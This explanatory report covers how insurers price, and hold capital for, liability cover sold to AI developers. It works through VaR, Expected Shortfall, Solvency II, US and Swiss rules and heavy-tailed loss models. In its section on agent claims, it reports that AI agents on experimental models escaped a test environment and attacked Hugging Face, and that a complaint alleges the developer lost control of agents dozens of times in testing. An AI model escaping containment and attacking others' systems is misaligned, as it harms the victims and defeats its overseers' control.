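# Pricing and Capital for AI Developers' Liability Insurance When Losses Are Heavy-Tailed and Dependent

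## From a claim against an AI developer to an insurer's capital and premium

Liability insurance pays what a business owes to people it has harmed, and usually the cost of defending the claim as well. The business pays a fixed premium at the start of the year, and the insurer takes on an uncertain cost in return. Some years are much worse than average, so the insurer also holds money of its own, called capital, to back the policy. Regulators set a minimum for this capital, the capital requirement. For every policy, the insurer's actuaries therefore have to work out how much premium to charge and how much capital to hold without knowing what the claims will be.

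Insurers can work from millions of past claims for motor insurance, but nobody has such a record for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The claims against these companies are recent, a few are enormous, and a single fault in a model can produce a great many at once.

These companies are developers, the businesses that make the model or the product. A deployer is a business that uses it, such as a bank that runs its customer service on a rented model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that developers and deployers both need two kinds of cover. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or operations. Liability cover pays when the policyholder's product harms someone else, who then sues. Liability losses are harder to estimate because a court or a negotiation sets the amount, often years after the harm.

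### Who sues, and for how much

The clearest figure comes from a copyright settlement. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a class of authors and publishers whose books the company had taken from pirate websites. AP (2026) reported a payment of about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, 91% of which their owners had claimed. An earlier judge in the case had held that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but acquiring pirated copies was not, so the settlement had little to do with anything Claude told a user. The total was large because one company's conduct affected so many books, although the sum for each was fairly modest.

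More such claims are coming. The case was one of dozens that copyright owners have brought, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Nearly 400 local newspapers sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in June 2026 (Copyhype, 2026). The combined federal copyright litigation against OpenAI has reached summary judgment, the stage at which a judge may decide claims without a trial. USA Today has since filed its own suit, according to the case-tracking blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

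Claims over deaths and injuries have no standard amount comparable to the $3,000 for a book, so an actuary has to guess at the size of each award as well as the number of awards. *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (MLex, 2025) reports that two advocacy groups filed seven suits in California in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private plaintiffs sued in October 2026 with the help of one of those groups, which had already brought a dozen cases, and that many of the earlier cases now run together in one coordinated California proceeding. The Guardian (2026) reported another 30 suits that all arose from one event, the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, in which eight people died.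 The suits were brought on behalf of victims and allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to carry out the attack.

Governments sue too. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of eight US states brought separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. The eight states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026), so the total depends almost wholly on what a court counts as one violation. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), in the newsletter Platformer, compares the suits to the consumer-protection cases that won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI answers that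 it has built stronger protections for young users than many rivals have. Law or policy wording often stops an insurer from paying fines, though it may still owe defence costs.

The state suits also involve faulty advice, namely dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Damages for such advice can be very small. After Air Canada's website chatbot misdescribed the airline's refund rules to a passenger in 2022, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, a deployer, to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Defamation rulings have so far been somewhat favorable to developers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement.

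The newest kind of claim concerns AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little or no human oversight. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, describes hundreds of agents at work over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A legal nonprofit had sued OpenAI over the same attack in September. The nonprofit's lawyers rely on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from pleading that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI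 calls the nonprofit's suit completely without merit. Hugging Face has not sued. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for $100 million worth of computing power instead. That is an opening request, not a measure of damage, but it is one of the few sums anyone has attached to harm by agents.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon allow more claims against AI developers. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data files. The directive gives no remedy for copyright infringement or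 a business's lost profits, so it is more relevant to claims by a chat assistant's users than to claims by a coding tool's corporate customers.

Those customers can also bring claims under their contracts. AI vendors' standard terms limit what they owe a customer to about 12 months of fees, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), which summarizes a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. But Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear certain losses in a customer's place, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on the company's documents. A developer's liability for an ordinary claim can therefore be capped while its liability for an indemnity claim from the same customer is not.

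Gallagher Re counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with filings growing 137% in the last year of the series. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright 11.2% and "personal injury" (mostly privacy violations) 10.2%. Testudo, a partner in the study, sells insurance against these suits, so it has a commercial interest in the risk looking large. A bigger problem for actuaries is that a lawsuit is only a possible loss, and these filings, many of them against deployers, have produced very few payments whose size is known outside the parties.

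### The cover that developers hold

Few figures on the leading developers' insurance are public. OpenAI reportedly has roughly $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Even if all of that applied to copyright claims, it would cover a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's. Insurers that specialise in AI offer at most $25–50 million per customer.

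CSIS says Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet, but Sellers reports only that insurance did not pay it in full, so insurers may have paid part of it. Sellers relied on the document that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company also warns in that filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from its future shareholders and tend to list every risk, so the passage is weak evidence of how much insurers could pay.

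Anthropic can afford to insure itself up to a point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand, enough that a $1.5 billion settlement is unpleasant but does not threaten the company's survival. A start-up that trained on the same pirated books would have no such reserves, and its claimants would depend on whatever insurance it had been able to buy.

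### Expected loss, premium and capital

Suppose an insurer considers a one-year policy for a small developer and believes the year will go in one of ten equally likely ways.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

The expected loss is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The ten losses add up to 30, so the expected loss is $3 million. An insurer that charged exactly this would break even over many such years, with nothing left for its costs or for the investors whose money is at risk in outcome 10. The premium is therefore

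premium = expected loss + risk loading + expenses,

where the risk loading is the payment for bearing risk.

Capital has to do with the right-hand end of the table. The usual yardstick is Value-at-Risk, or VaR, the loss level that is exceeded with at most a stated probability p over a stated period. Writing L for the year's loss,

VaR_p = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ p.

At p = 10% the VaR here is $6 million, because only one outcome in ten is worse. At p = 20% it is $2 million. (Many authors label VaR by 1 − p instead, so they call the p = 10% case "90% VaR".) Regulators choose a much smaller p, which a ten-row table is too coarse to show, but the reasoning is the same.

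VaR marks the edge of the bad region and is blind to what lies beyond it. If outcome 10 cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the 10% VaR would still be $6 million, though the expected loss would have jumped to $21 million. The insurer would then hold less capital than it expects to pay in an average year. Expected Shortfall, or ES, repairs this by averaging over the worst fraction p of outcomes:

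ES_p = (1/p) × the integral of VaR_u for u from 0 to p.

In the original table, the 10% ES is outcome 10, $20 million, and the 20% ES is the average of the last two outcomes, $13 million. With the $200 million disaster in the last column, the 10% ES becomes $200 million. Because ES is this sensitive to the last column, using it requires knowing what that column contains, which is not known for AI developers.

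The choice between the measures reaches the customer's bill. Say the insurer holds capital equal to the 10% VaR and its investors want a return of 10% a year on it. The risk loading is then 10% of $6 million, and the premium before expenses comes to $3.6 million. If the insurer holds the 10% ES instead, the loading is $2 million and the premium $5 million, for the same policy and the same beliefs about losses. (Some capital rules subtract the expected loss from VaR, on the ground that the premium already supplies it. Counting the whole VaR as capital is simpler and still works when a loss model has no finite average.)

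Most insurance needs far less capital per policy than this table suggests, because insurers pool risks. Take 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim. A company that insured just one of them would need the full $100,000 to cover its claims in all but 0.5% of years. Across the whole pool, the insurer expects 100 claims, with a standard deviation of only about 10 if claims are independent. In all but 0.5% of years, the pool produces no more than about 126 claims, or $12.6 million, so the insurer needs $1,260 of capital per policy. Higher and lower losses than expected largely offset each other, and more so in a larger pool, because the standard deviation of the average loss falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of policies. This result requires single losses to be modest, so that none can swamp the rest, and independent, so that they do not all arrive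 in the same year. AI liability may break the first condition because its losses can be heavy-tailed, and the second because thousands of businesses may depend on the same model.

### A developer with two products

To see what happens when either condition fails, it helps to have a case small enough to compute by hand. Imagine a developer that sells a chat assistant and a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a customer's behalf. Each product causes exactly one liability loss a year. Call the loss X and measure it in millions of dollars. For both products,

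P(X > x) = (1/x)^alpha for x of at least 1.

These figures are invented, and a real product would have some years with no losses and others with several. In the formula, the exponent alpha, called the tail index, controls how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size increases. A smaller alpha makes large losses more likely. A loss above $10 million occurs in one year in a hundred when alpha = 2 and in one year in ten when alpha = 1.

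VaR follows in one line. Setting (1/x)^alpha equal to p and solving for x gives

VaR_p = (1/p)^(1/alpha).

For alpha = 2 and p = 0.5%, this is the square root of 200, so an insurer covering only the chat assistant would hold about $14.1 million. The expected loss is alpha/(alpha − 1) for alpha above 1, which here is $2 million. ES is larger than VaR by the same factor, so it is $28.3 million. The figures for the coding agent alone are the same. The formula does not specify how the two losses move together, so that requires a separate assumption.

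The frequency of very large losses depends heavily on alpha. A loss the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement corresponds to x = 1,500. Either product would produce a loss that large about once in 2.25 million years at alpha = 2, and about once in 1,500 years at alpha = 1.

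## How insurance regulators set capital

The 0.5% behind the chat assistant's $14.1 million comes from Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, which requires capital equal to the VaR of an insurer's own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year. Own funds are roughly assets minus liabilities, so the insurer needs enough of them to stay solvent in all but one year in 200. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, the EU insurance authority's copy of the rule, requires the calculation to cover insurance losses, falling investments, debtors who default, and operational failures, for both current business and business the insurer expects to write over the next 12 months. For current business, it counts only unexpected losses. Subtracting the assistant's expected loss of $2 million on that basis leaves $12.1 million.

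The one-year horizon is poorly suited to liability insurance. A lawsuit filed this year may take five years to settle, but a one-year calculation counts only increases in the insurer's estimate of its cost during that year.

Article 102 of *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires insurers to calculate their Solvency Capital Requirement at least once a year, hold own funds that cover the last reported figure, and monitor both between calculations. An insurer that falls short has two months to give its supervisor a recovery plan and normally six months to meet the requirement again. The Minimum Capital Requirement is a lower threshold, set between 25% and 45% of the Solvency Capital Requirement. An insurer that falls below this minimum and cannot recover within three months loses its licence.

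### The standard formula on two lines of business

Most European insurers do not estimate a VaR themselves. They use a standard formula, which multiplies the size of each line of business by a fixed factor. Its main charge for non-life insurance covers premium risk, the chance that next year's claims exceed what the premiums allow for, and reserve risk, the chance that the money set aside for past claims proves too little. The charge is

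capital = 3 × standard deviation × volume,

where the volume is the premiums plus the reserves and the standard deviation is a percentage that the regulator sets for each line.

Regulators use three standard deviations because they had in mind a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right, as insurance losses are. With a standard deviation of 14%, its 99.5% point lies 2.98 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.58 for a normal distribution.

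The 14% is the premium-risk figure for general liability in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No …/.. supplementing Directive 2009/138/EC* (2014). For property it is 8%. Take an insurer that earns €100 million of premium in each line, all in one region, and has no reserves and no reinsurance (insurance that an insurer buys for itself). Then

- general liability alone needs 3 × 14% × 100 = €42 million;
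- property alone needs 3 × 8% × 100 = €24 million.

The two charges add up to €66 million, but the insurer may hold less, because both lines seldom have their worst year together. The Commission's matrix gives the pair a correlation of 0.25, and the combined charge is

√(42² + 24² + 2 × 0.25 × 42 × 24) = €53.3 million.

The diversification ratio, pooled capital divided by the sum of the separate amounts, is 0.81. (The regulation reaches the same result in a different order. The article *Standard deviation for non-life premium and reserve risk* combines the standard deviations of the lines, and a separate article multiplies the result by three and by the volume.) Every correlation between different lines in the matrix is either 0.25 or 0.5. These round figures are judgements, since nobody could have estimated the correlations to a second decimal place from the data.

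Liability claims stay open for years, so an insurer's reserves soon exceed its premiums. If the same insurer later holds €200 million of general liability reserves, its charge for that line rises from €42 million to about €94 million, using the Commission's 11% for reserve risk.

### When the square root is exact

If the two losses are jointly normal, their sum is also normal, and the VaR of each line and of the sum lies the same number q of standard deviations above its own mean. The variance of the sum is σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation. Multiplying by q² and taking the square root gives exactly the regulator's formula, with each line's capital equal to qσ.

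The argument holds whenever q is the same for the parts and the whole. This is true of every elliptical distribution, meaning one whose joint density has elliptical contours. Student's t distribution is elliptical and can have quite heavy tails, so heavy tails alone do not invalidate the formula.

The square-root formula fails for liability losses because they are skewed. An insurer can lose far more than it expects on a policy but can't pay less than nothing, so q differs from line to line and changes again when the lines are added. The problem is worse for the two-product developer, because with a tail index of 2 or less the variance is infinite, and the formula lacks the finite standard deviation and defined correlation it requires. An actuary can still put VaRs into the square root, but because ρ cannot exceed 1, the result cannot exceed their sum. With a tail index below 1, even independent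 losses can require more capital than that sum.

### Where AI liability falls

The standard formula has no separate class for AI. The Commission defines general liability as all liabilities except those from motor vehicles and from ships, aircraft and other transport. Wrongful-death claims over a chatbot therefore fall under general liability and carry the same 14% as claims from customers who slip on a shop's wet floor. A crash caused by self-driving software would usually count as motor liability. If a coding agent takes down a customer's systems and the customer claims on its own policy for lost revenue, the loss counts as miscellaneous financial loss, which has a correlation of 0.5 with general liability.

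A separate charge deals with liability catastrophes. EIOPA's *Liability risk sub-module* sets the size of the catastrophe at a factor times next year's gross premium. The factors are in *Annex XI. Liability risk groups, risk factors and correlation coefficients* (2020):

| Type of liability cover | Catastrophe loss as a share of annual premium |
|---|---|
| Professional malpractice | 100% |
| Employers' liability | 160% |
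| Directors' and officers' liability | 160% |
| Other general liability | 100% |
| Non-proportional reinsurance of general liability | 210% |

Non-proportional reinsurance pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. A developer's cover would fall under malpractice if it concerns professional services to clients, and otherwise mostly under other general liability. The factor is 100% in both cases, so an insurer with €100 million of AI premium has to assume an immediate loss of €100 million.

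The rule also sets the number of claims that make up the loss, which affects how much the reinsurers pay. The insurer divides the loss by 1.15 times the largest policy limit and takes the next integer above the result. If the loss is €100 million and the largest limit is €25 million, 100/28.75 is about 3.5, so the insurer assumes four claims of €25 million each. If its reinsurance pays up to €20 million of each claim above the first €5 million, the insurer keeps 4 × 5 = €20 million. If it has sold even one policy in the group without a limit, the rule treats the whole €100 million as a single claim, and the insurer keeps €80 million under the same reinsurance.

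Three features of this charge suit AI badly. First, it grows with premium, not with the number of customers who depend on one model. A thousand policies at €100,000 each, with limits of €5 million, bring in €100 million of premium and expose the insurer to €5 billion of claims, but the charge assumes a catastrophe loss of only €100 million. Second, the charge falls when the insurer underprices its policies. Halving every premium halves the charge, though the risk is the same. Third, the charge depends on how the insurer classifies its policies. The annex gives malpractice and other general liability a correlation of 0.25, so splitting the €100 million of premium evenly between them cuts the gross charge to √(50² + 50² + 2 × 0.25 × 50 × 50), or €79 million, even if one faulty model would set off claims under both.

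The formula allows for more diversification when it combines catastrophe charges. EIOPA's *Man-made catastrophe risk sub-module* combines the charges for liability, motor, marine, aviation, fire and credit by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which amounts to assuming zero correlation. A similar EIOPA rule combines the man-made total with natural catastrophes and with a group of others that includes business-interruption losses. So if a fault in a coding agent caused both lawsuits and lost revenue, the formula would treat the two losses as uncorrelated.

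For an insurer that sells only AI liability, with €100 million of premium and no reinsurance or reserves, the ordinary charge is €42 million and the catastrophe charge is €100 million. The formula combines them using a correlation of 0.25, which gives a total of about €118 million, or 1.18 times premium. For the chat assistant with a tail index of 2, a policy priced at the expected loss plus 10% of VaR has a premium of $3.4 million. The formula then requires $4.0 million of capital, while the unexpected loss at 99.5% is $12.1 million. The formula was not designed for a company with one policy, and the gap would be much smaller for a large book of unrelated policies. But a book of AI policies may be less diversified than its number of customers suggests.

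### What the Solvency II review changes

The EU has just finished its first full review of these rules and kept the 99.5% standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) came out in February, and the revised framework applies from 30 January 2027 (EIOPA, 2026).

For liability insurers, the changes mostly concern reinsurance. Until now, every general liability insurer could multiply the 14% by 80% as an allowance for non-proportional reinsurance, whether or not it had bought any. From 2027, only insurers that have such reinsurance for the line may do so. The insurer in the example has none, so its general liability charge would rise from €33.6 million under the old text to the €42 million shown. The Commission will also recognise adverse development covers, which are reinsurance that pays when old claims cost more than the insurer reserved. These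 could help with AI suits that last for years, if a reinsurer will sell the cover.

The Commission also criticises reinsurance contracts that protect against the extreme scenarios in the standard formula and little else. In future, capital relief must be proportionate to the risk the reinsurer actually takes on. Otherwise, an insurer could get capital relief for reinsurance that covers the formula's four hypothetical claims of €25 million while remaining exposed to a thousand smaller ones. The regulation amends the articles on motor, marine, aviation and fire catastrophes, but not the article on liability catastrophes. It also lowers to 4.75% the cost-of-capital rate that insurers use to value their liabilities.

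### Internal models and Lloyd's

An insurer whose risks don't fit the standard formula can ask its supervisor to approve an internal model. The supervisor checks the model's data and statistics, and whether managers use it to run the business. The directive prescribes no particular loss distribution, so an AI insurer could use a power law for claim sizes, record which foundation model each customer relies on, and simulate years in which one of those models fails. It may also use a different risk measure or time period if policyholders get equivalent protection. Under the revised rules, it must explain that equivalence in its public report.

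Cyber insurers have already had to build models of this sort. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the usual actuarial model, in which a year's loss is the sum of a random number of independent claims, each of random size. It then lets the claim rate vary with factors that many firms share, such as the discovery of a flaw in common software. Claims at different firms are independent once the rate is known, but a high rate raises expected claims at all of them. Awiszus and colleagues note that dependence matters especially for capital, because the risk measures depend on the extreme tail. They separately classify losses that spread from firm to firm, such as those from a computer worm, because these need network models. Losses from an AI agent that attacks other companies' systems might belong in that class.

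An insurer may be free to choose its method but still lack the data to use it. To keep the standard formula but replace its percentages with figures from its own experience, an insurer needs at least five years of suitable claims, which hardly any insurer has for AI. An insurer with an internal model can use expert judgement instead, but the supervisor must approve that judgement.

Lloyd's of London, a market in which dozens of syndicates write insurance with capital from their members, uses internal models throughout. Each syndicate models its own losses and calculates a 99.5% VaR over the period until the last claim is settled, which suits liability much better than a one-year horizon. Lloyd's reviews the figure and adds an uplift, which has been 35% in recent years, so a syndicate with a modelled requirement of £100 million needs £135 million from its members. Lloyd's checks members' capital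 twice a year, and a member that is short has to deposit more money or write less business. A central fund can pay claims when a member cannot, so a syndicate that misjudged AI liability could cost members of other syndicates money. Lloyd's also calculates a 99.5% requirement for the market as a whole.

### US risk-based capital

American states regulate each insurer separately, using a formula from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body. The formula as a whole is not calibrated to a confidence level. For each line of business, the insurer multiplies its reserves and premiums by industry factors, which it adjusts partly for its own claims record. AI policies would normally fall under "other liability" or "products liability". The formula then combines the reserve and premium charges with charges for investments, credit and natural catastrophes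 by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, with no correlation terms. For example, a reserve charge of $60 million and a premium charge of $80 million combine to $100 million.

The credit for spreading business over several lines depends only on the largest line's share. The capital charge is multiplied by 0.7 plus 0.3 times that share, so two equal lines get a 15% discount whether or not their losses are related. The catastrophe charge covers natural perils such as hurricanes and earthquakes and has no counterpart to the European charge for liability catastrophes.

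In the United States, set thresholds determine how regulators respond when an insurer's capital falls short. Regulators compare the insurer's capital with half the result of the risk-based capital formula, an amount called the authorized control level. Below 200% of that level, the insurer must submit a plan. Below 150%, the regulator examines the company and can order changes. The regulator may take control of the company below 100% and must do so below 70%.

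### Switzerland and Expected Shortfall

The Swiss Solvency Test has the same one-year horizon as Solvency II but uses a different risk measure. It compares target capital, which measures the risks an insurer has taken on, with risk-bearing capital, which measures its ability to carry them (FINMA, 2007). The target is the 99% Expected Shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of years. Insurers also evaluate a list of predefined scenarios, and a regulator worried about AI could add the failure of a widely used model to the list. When risk-bearing capital falls below the target, FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, asks for remedies, and it has long used further thresholds at 80% and 33% for harsher measures.

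For normal losses the choice of yardstick hardly matters. The 99.5% VaR lies 2.58 standard deviations above the mean and the 99% ES 2.67. For the chat assistant it matters a good deal, and more as the tail gets heavier:

| Tail index (alpha) | 99.5% VaR ($ million) | 99% ES ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 34.2 | 64.6 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 82.7 | 278.5 | 3.4 |
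| 1 | 200 | infinite | – |

The lower rows cover realistic cases. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that the default tail indices for large losses from FINMA, the Swiss regulator, lie between 1 and 2 for most types of damage insurance and equal 1 for some aircraft insurance. FINMA's capital rule averages losses over the tail, but the index it suggests for those aircraft losses implies that the average is infinite.

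A cap on the loss removes the contradiction. The cap can be a policy limit or a very large amount at which the actuary cuts off the distribution. The capital then depends on the cap. With a tail index of 1, a probability p and a cap of M, the ES is (1 + ln(pM))/p, with amounts in millions of dollars. For p = 1%, the ES is $330 million with a cap of $1 billion and $561 million with a cap of $10 billion, while VaR is $100 million in both cases. This sensitivity is useful to know when the cap is a policy limit, but when the cap is the actuary's guess at the largest possible verdict, the guess largely sets the capital. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. They add that a finite average in the data cannot rule out an infinite-mean model, because the average of any set of past claims is finite.

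### Value-at-Risk against Expected Shortfall

The theoretical case for ES goes back to 1999, when Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues set out four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure. A loss that is larger in every outcome must not require less capital. Adding a fixed cost must raise the capital by exactly that amount. Doubling the losses must double the capital. The capital for two risks combined must never exceed the sum of the capital for each alone, a property called subadditivity. ES meets all four conditions, but VaR fails the last.

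Suppose two unrelated policies each have a 0.4% chance of a $100 million claim. Each policy's VaR at the 99.5% level is zero, because the chance of a claim is below 0.5%. The chance of at least one claim from the pair is about 0.8%, so the pair's VaR is $100 million. The ES over the worst 0.5% of outcomes is $80 million for each policy alone, or $160 million in total, but about $100 million for the pair, so under ES pooling saves capital, as expected.

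Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues questioned in 2008 whether regulators should want subadditivity. When two insurers are separate companies, the failure of one leaves the other's policyholders unharmed. After a merger, one disaster can use up the capital of both, so a measure that grants a large discount for merging may leave policyholders worse protected than before. This is a fair objection about the size of the discount, but it does little to justify a measure that requires no capital for a $100 million policy.

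VaR has the practical advantage that a supervisor can easily check it by comparing how often losses exceed the stated level with the stated probability. ES is harder to test because the size of each excess matters too. Gneiting proved in 2011 that no scoring rule can rank forecasts of ES alone, though later work found rules that score ES and VaR together. Bank regulators now base capital for trading losses on ES but still backtest with VaR.

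Ease of backtesting counts for little in AI liability insurance, because insurers have only one underwriting result a year, while banks have a trading result every day. If a model's 99.5% level is so wrong that losses exceed it in 2% of years instead of 0.5%, there is still a 67% chance of no excess in 20 years, compared with 90% for a correct model. AI liability insurance doesn't have 20 years of results.

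VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the 99.5% level, while ES, for a tail index near 1, mostly reflects an assumption about losses nobody has seen. ES seems the better measure for policies with firm limits, because the insurer knows the limits and they cap the worst case. Without limits, ES may be infinite.

### What supervisors have asked about AI

Supervisors' main publications on AI in 2025 covered insurers' own use of it. In July the International Association of Insurance Supervisors issued a paper on supervising that use, and in August an EIOPA opinion set out how insurers should govern the AI they use in pricing, underwriting and claims. About half of US states have adopted an NAIC bulletin under which insurers should have a written programme for their use of AI. None of these documents sets a capital charge for policies sold to AI developers. When EIOPA announced the last of its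 rules for the Solvency II review in July 2026, it highlighted liquidity, the risk margin and an adjustment to the value of long-term liabilities.

Under the revised European rules, an insurer's regular report to its supervisor must describe material risks that the capital calculation misses, and its public report must describe material concentrations of risk. An insurer with hundreds of customers that rely on one foundation model would struggle to argue that neither requirement applies. The Commission also requires insurers to guard against relying too heavily on past data, but only for trends related to climate change. Past data are an even poorer guide to AI claims, because the products change within months and courts have settled few of the legal questions.

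In 2017 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority told insurers to identify and manage their "silent" cyber exposure, meaning losses under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude cyber events. Starting in 2020, Lloyd's phased in a requirement that its syndicates state in each policy whether it covers cyber losses. Doing the same for AI would mean finding every professional, product and directors' liability policy that could pay for a model's failure without mentioning AI, and then asking the policyholders which model they use.

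## How large a single loss can be

Actuaries split a year's claims into frequency, the number of losses, and severity, the size of each one. They estimate the two separately because the evidence for them differs. A company that pays a thousand small claims a year can estimate frequency well, but it may never have seen a claim large enough to ruin it. The chat assistant and the coding agent each cause exactly one loss a year, so only severity has affected their capital up to this point.

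### The Pareto distribution

The formula for those losses, P(X > x) = (1/x)^alpha, is a Pareto distribution whose smallest loss is $1 million. If the smallest loss is θ instead, the formula becomes

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^alpha for x of at least θ.

Under a Pareto distribution, doubling the loss amount divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^alpha, no matter how large the amount is. At alpha = 2, a loss above $20 million is a quarter as likely as one above $10 million, and a loss above $2 billion is a quarter as likely as one above $1 billion. Under an exponential distribution with the same average of $2 million, a loss above $20 million would be about 1/150 as likely as one above $10 million, and a billion-dollar loss would in practice never happen. The lognormal distribution lies between the two, since each further doubling cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. Actuaries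 model motor claims with lognormal distributions and fire claims with Pareto distributions, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026).

The tail index also determines which averages are finite. The expected loss is the sum of the contributions from losses of $1–2 million, $2–4 million, $4–8 million and so on. At alpha = 2, these bands contribute $1 million, $0.5 million, $0.25 million and so on, for a total of $2 million. At alpha = 1, every band contributes the same $0.69 million, so the sum grows without limit and the expected loss is infinite. At alpha = 0.7, each band contributes 23% more than the one below it. The variance averages squared losses, so it is finite only when alpha is above 2. In general, the average of X^n is alpha/(alpha − n) when alpha is above n, and infinite otherwise.

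VaR, by contrast, is finite at every tail index. At p = 0.5% the earlier formula (1/p)^(1/alpha) becomes 200^(1/alpha):

| Tail index (alpha) | Median loss ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) | Standard deviation ($ million) | 99.5% VaR ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | infinite | 14.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | infinite | 34.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | infinite | – | 200 |
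| 0.7 | 2.7 | infinite | – | 1,937 |

As alpha falls from 2 to 0.7, the median loss roughly doubles, while the capital rises 137-fold. An insurer could learn very little about alpha from a handful of ordinary claims.

### Losses above a high threshold

Real claims rarely follow one power law from the smallest to the largest, and an actuary who assumes that they do can get absurd results. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) analyses 3,792 cyber losses from Advisen, a commercial database. One of the simpler methods it tests fits a Pareto distribution to all the losses in an industry. For information companies, whose smallest loss was $1 and whose median loss was about $38,000, this gives a tail index of 0.09 and a 99.5% VaR of more than 10^25 dollars. The small losses cause this result, because the method treats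 the wide range between $1 and an ordinary loss as part of the tail.

The remedy is to set the small losses aside and model only the excess over a high threshold u. Actuaries use the generalized Pareto distribution for this:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and ξ equals 1/alpha when the tail is a power law. In the running example, the formula is exact at any threshold u, with β = u/alpha, because a loss that exceeds u also exceeds u + y with probability (1 + y/u)^(−alpha).

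For other distributions the formula is an approximation that improves as the threshold rises. Chen and Wang explain that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that generalized Pareto distributions are the only possible limits for excesses over a high threshold. The theorem does for large losses roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. An actuary doesn't need to know how small claims behave, which helps a reinsurer that pays only above a threshold. The actuary also doesn't have to assume a heavy tail, since the family includes the exponential distribution (ξ = 0) and distributions with a fixed maximum (ξ below 0). But the theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be, and raising it leaves fewer claims to fit.

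*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) uses an algorithm to set the threshold for 60,985 losses that victims of cybercrime had reported to the French gendarmerie. The algorithm fitted a lognormal distribution to losses below about €10,000 and a generalized Pareto distribution to the 3.4% above.

### Several losses in one year

A developer with many customers will have more than one loss a year. Suppose the chat assistant causes λ independent losses a year on average. For a very large x, the chance that at least one of them exceeds x is about λ times the chance for a single loss. When tails are heavy, a disastrous total almost always comes from one enormous loss, not from many fairly bad ones, so the chance that the year's total exceeds x is about the same. Setting λ(1/x)^alpha equal to p gives the single-loss approximation:

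VaR_p of the year's total ≈ (λ/p)^(1/alpha).

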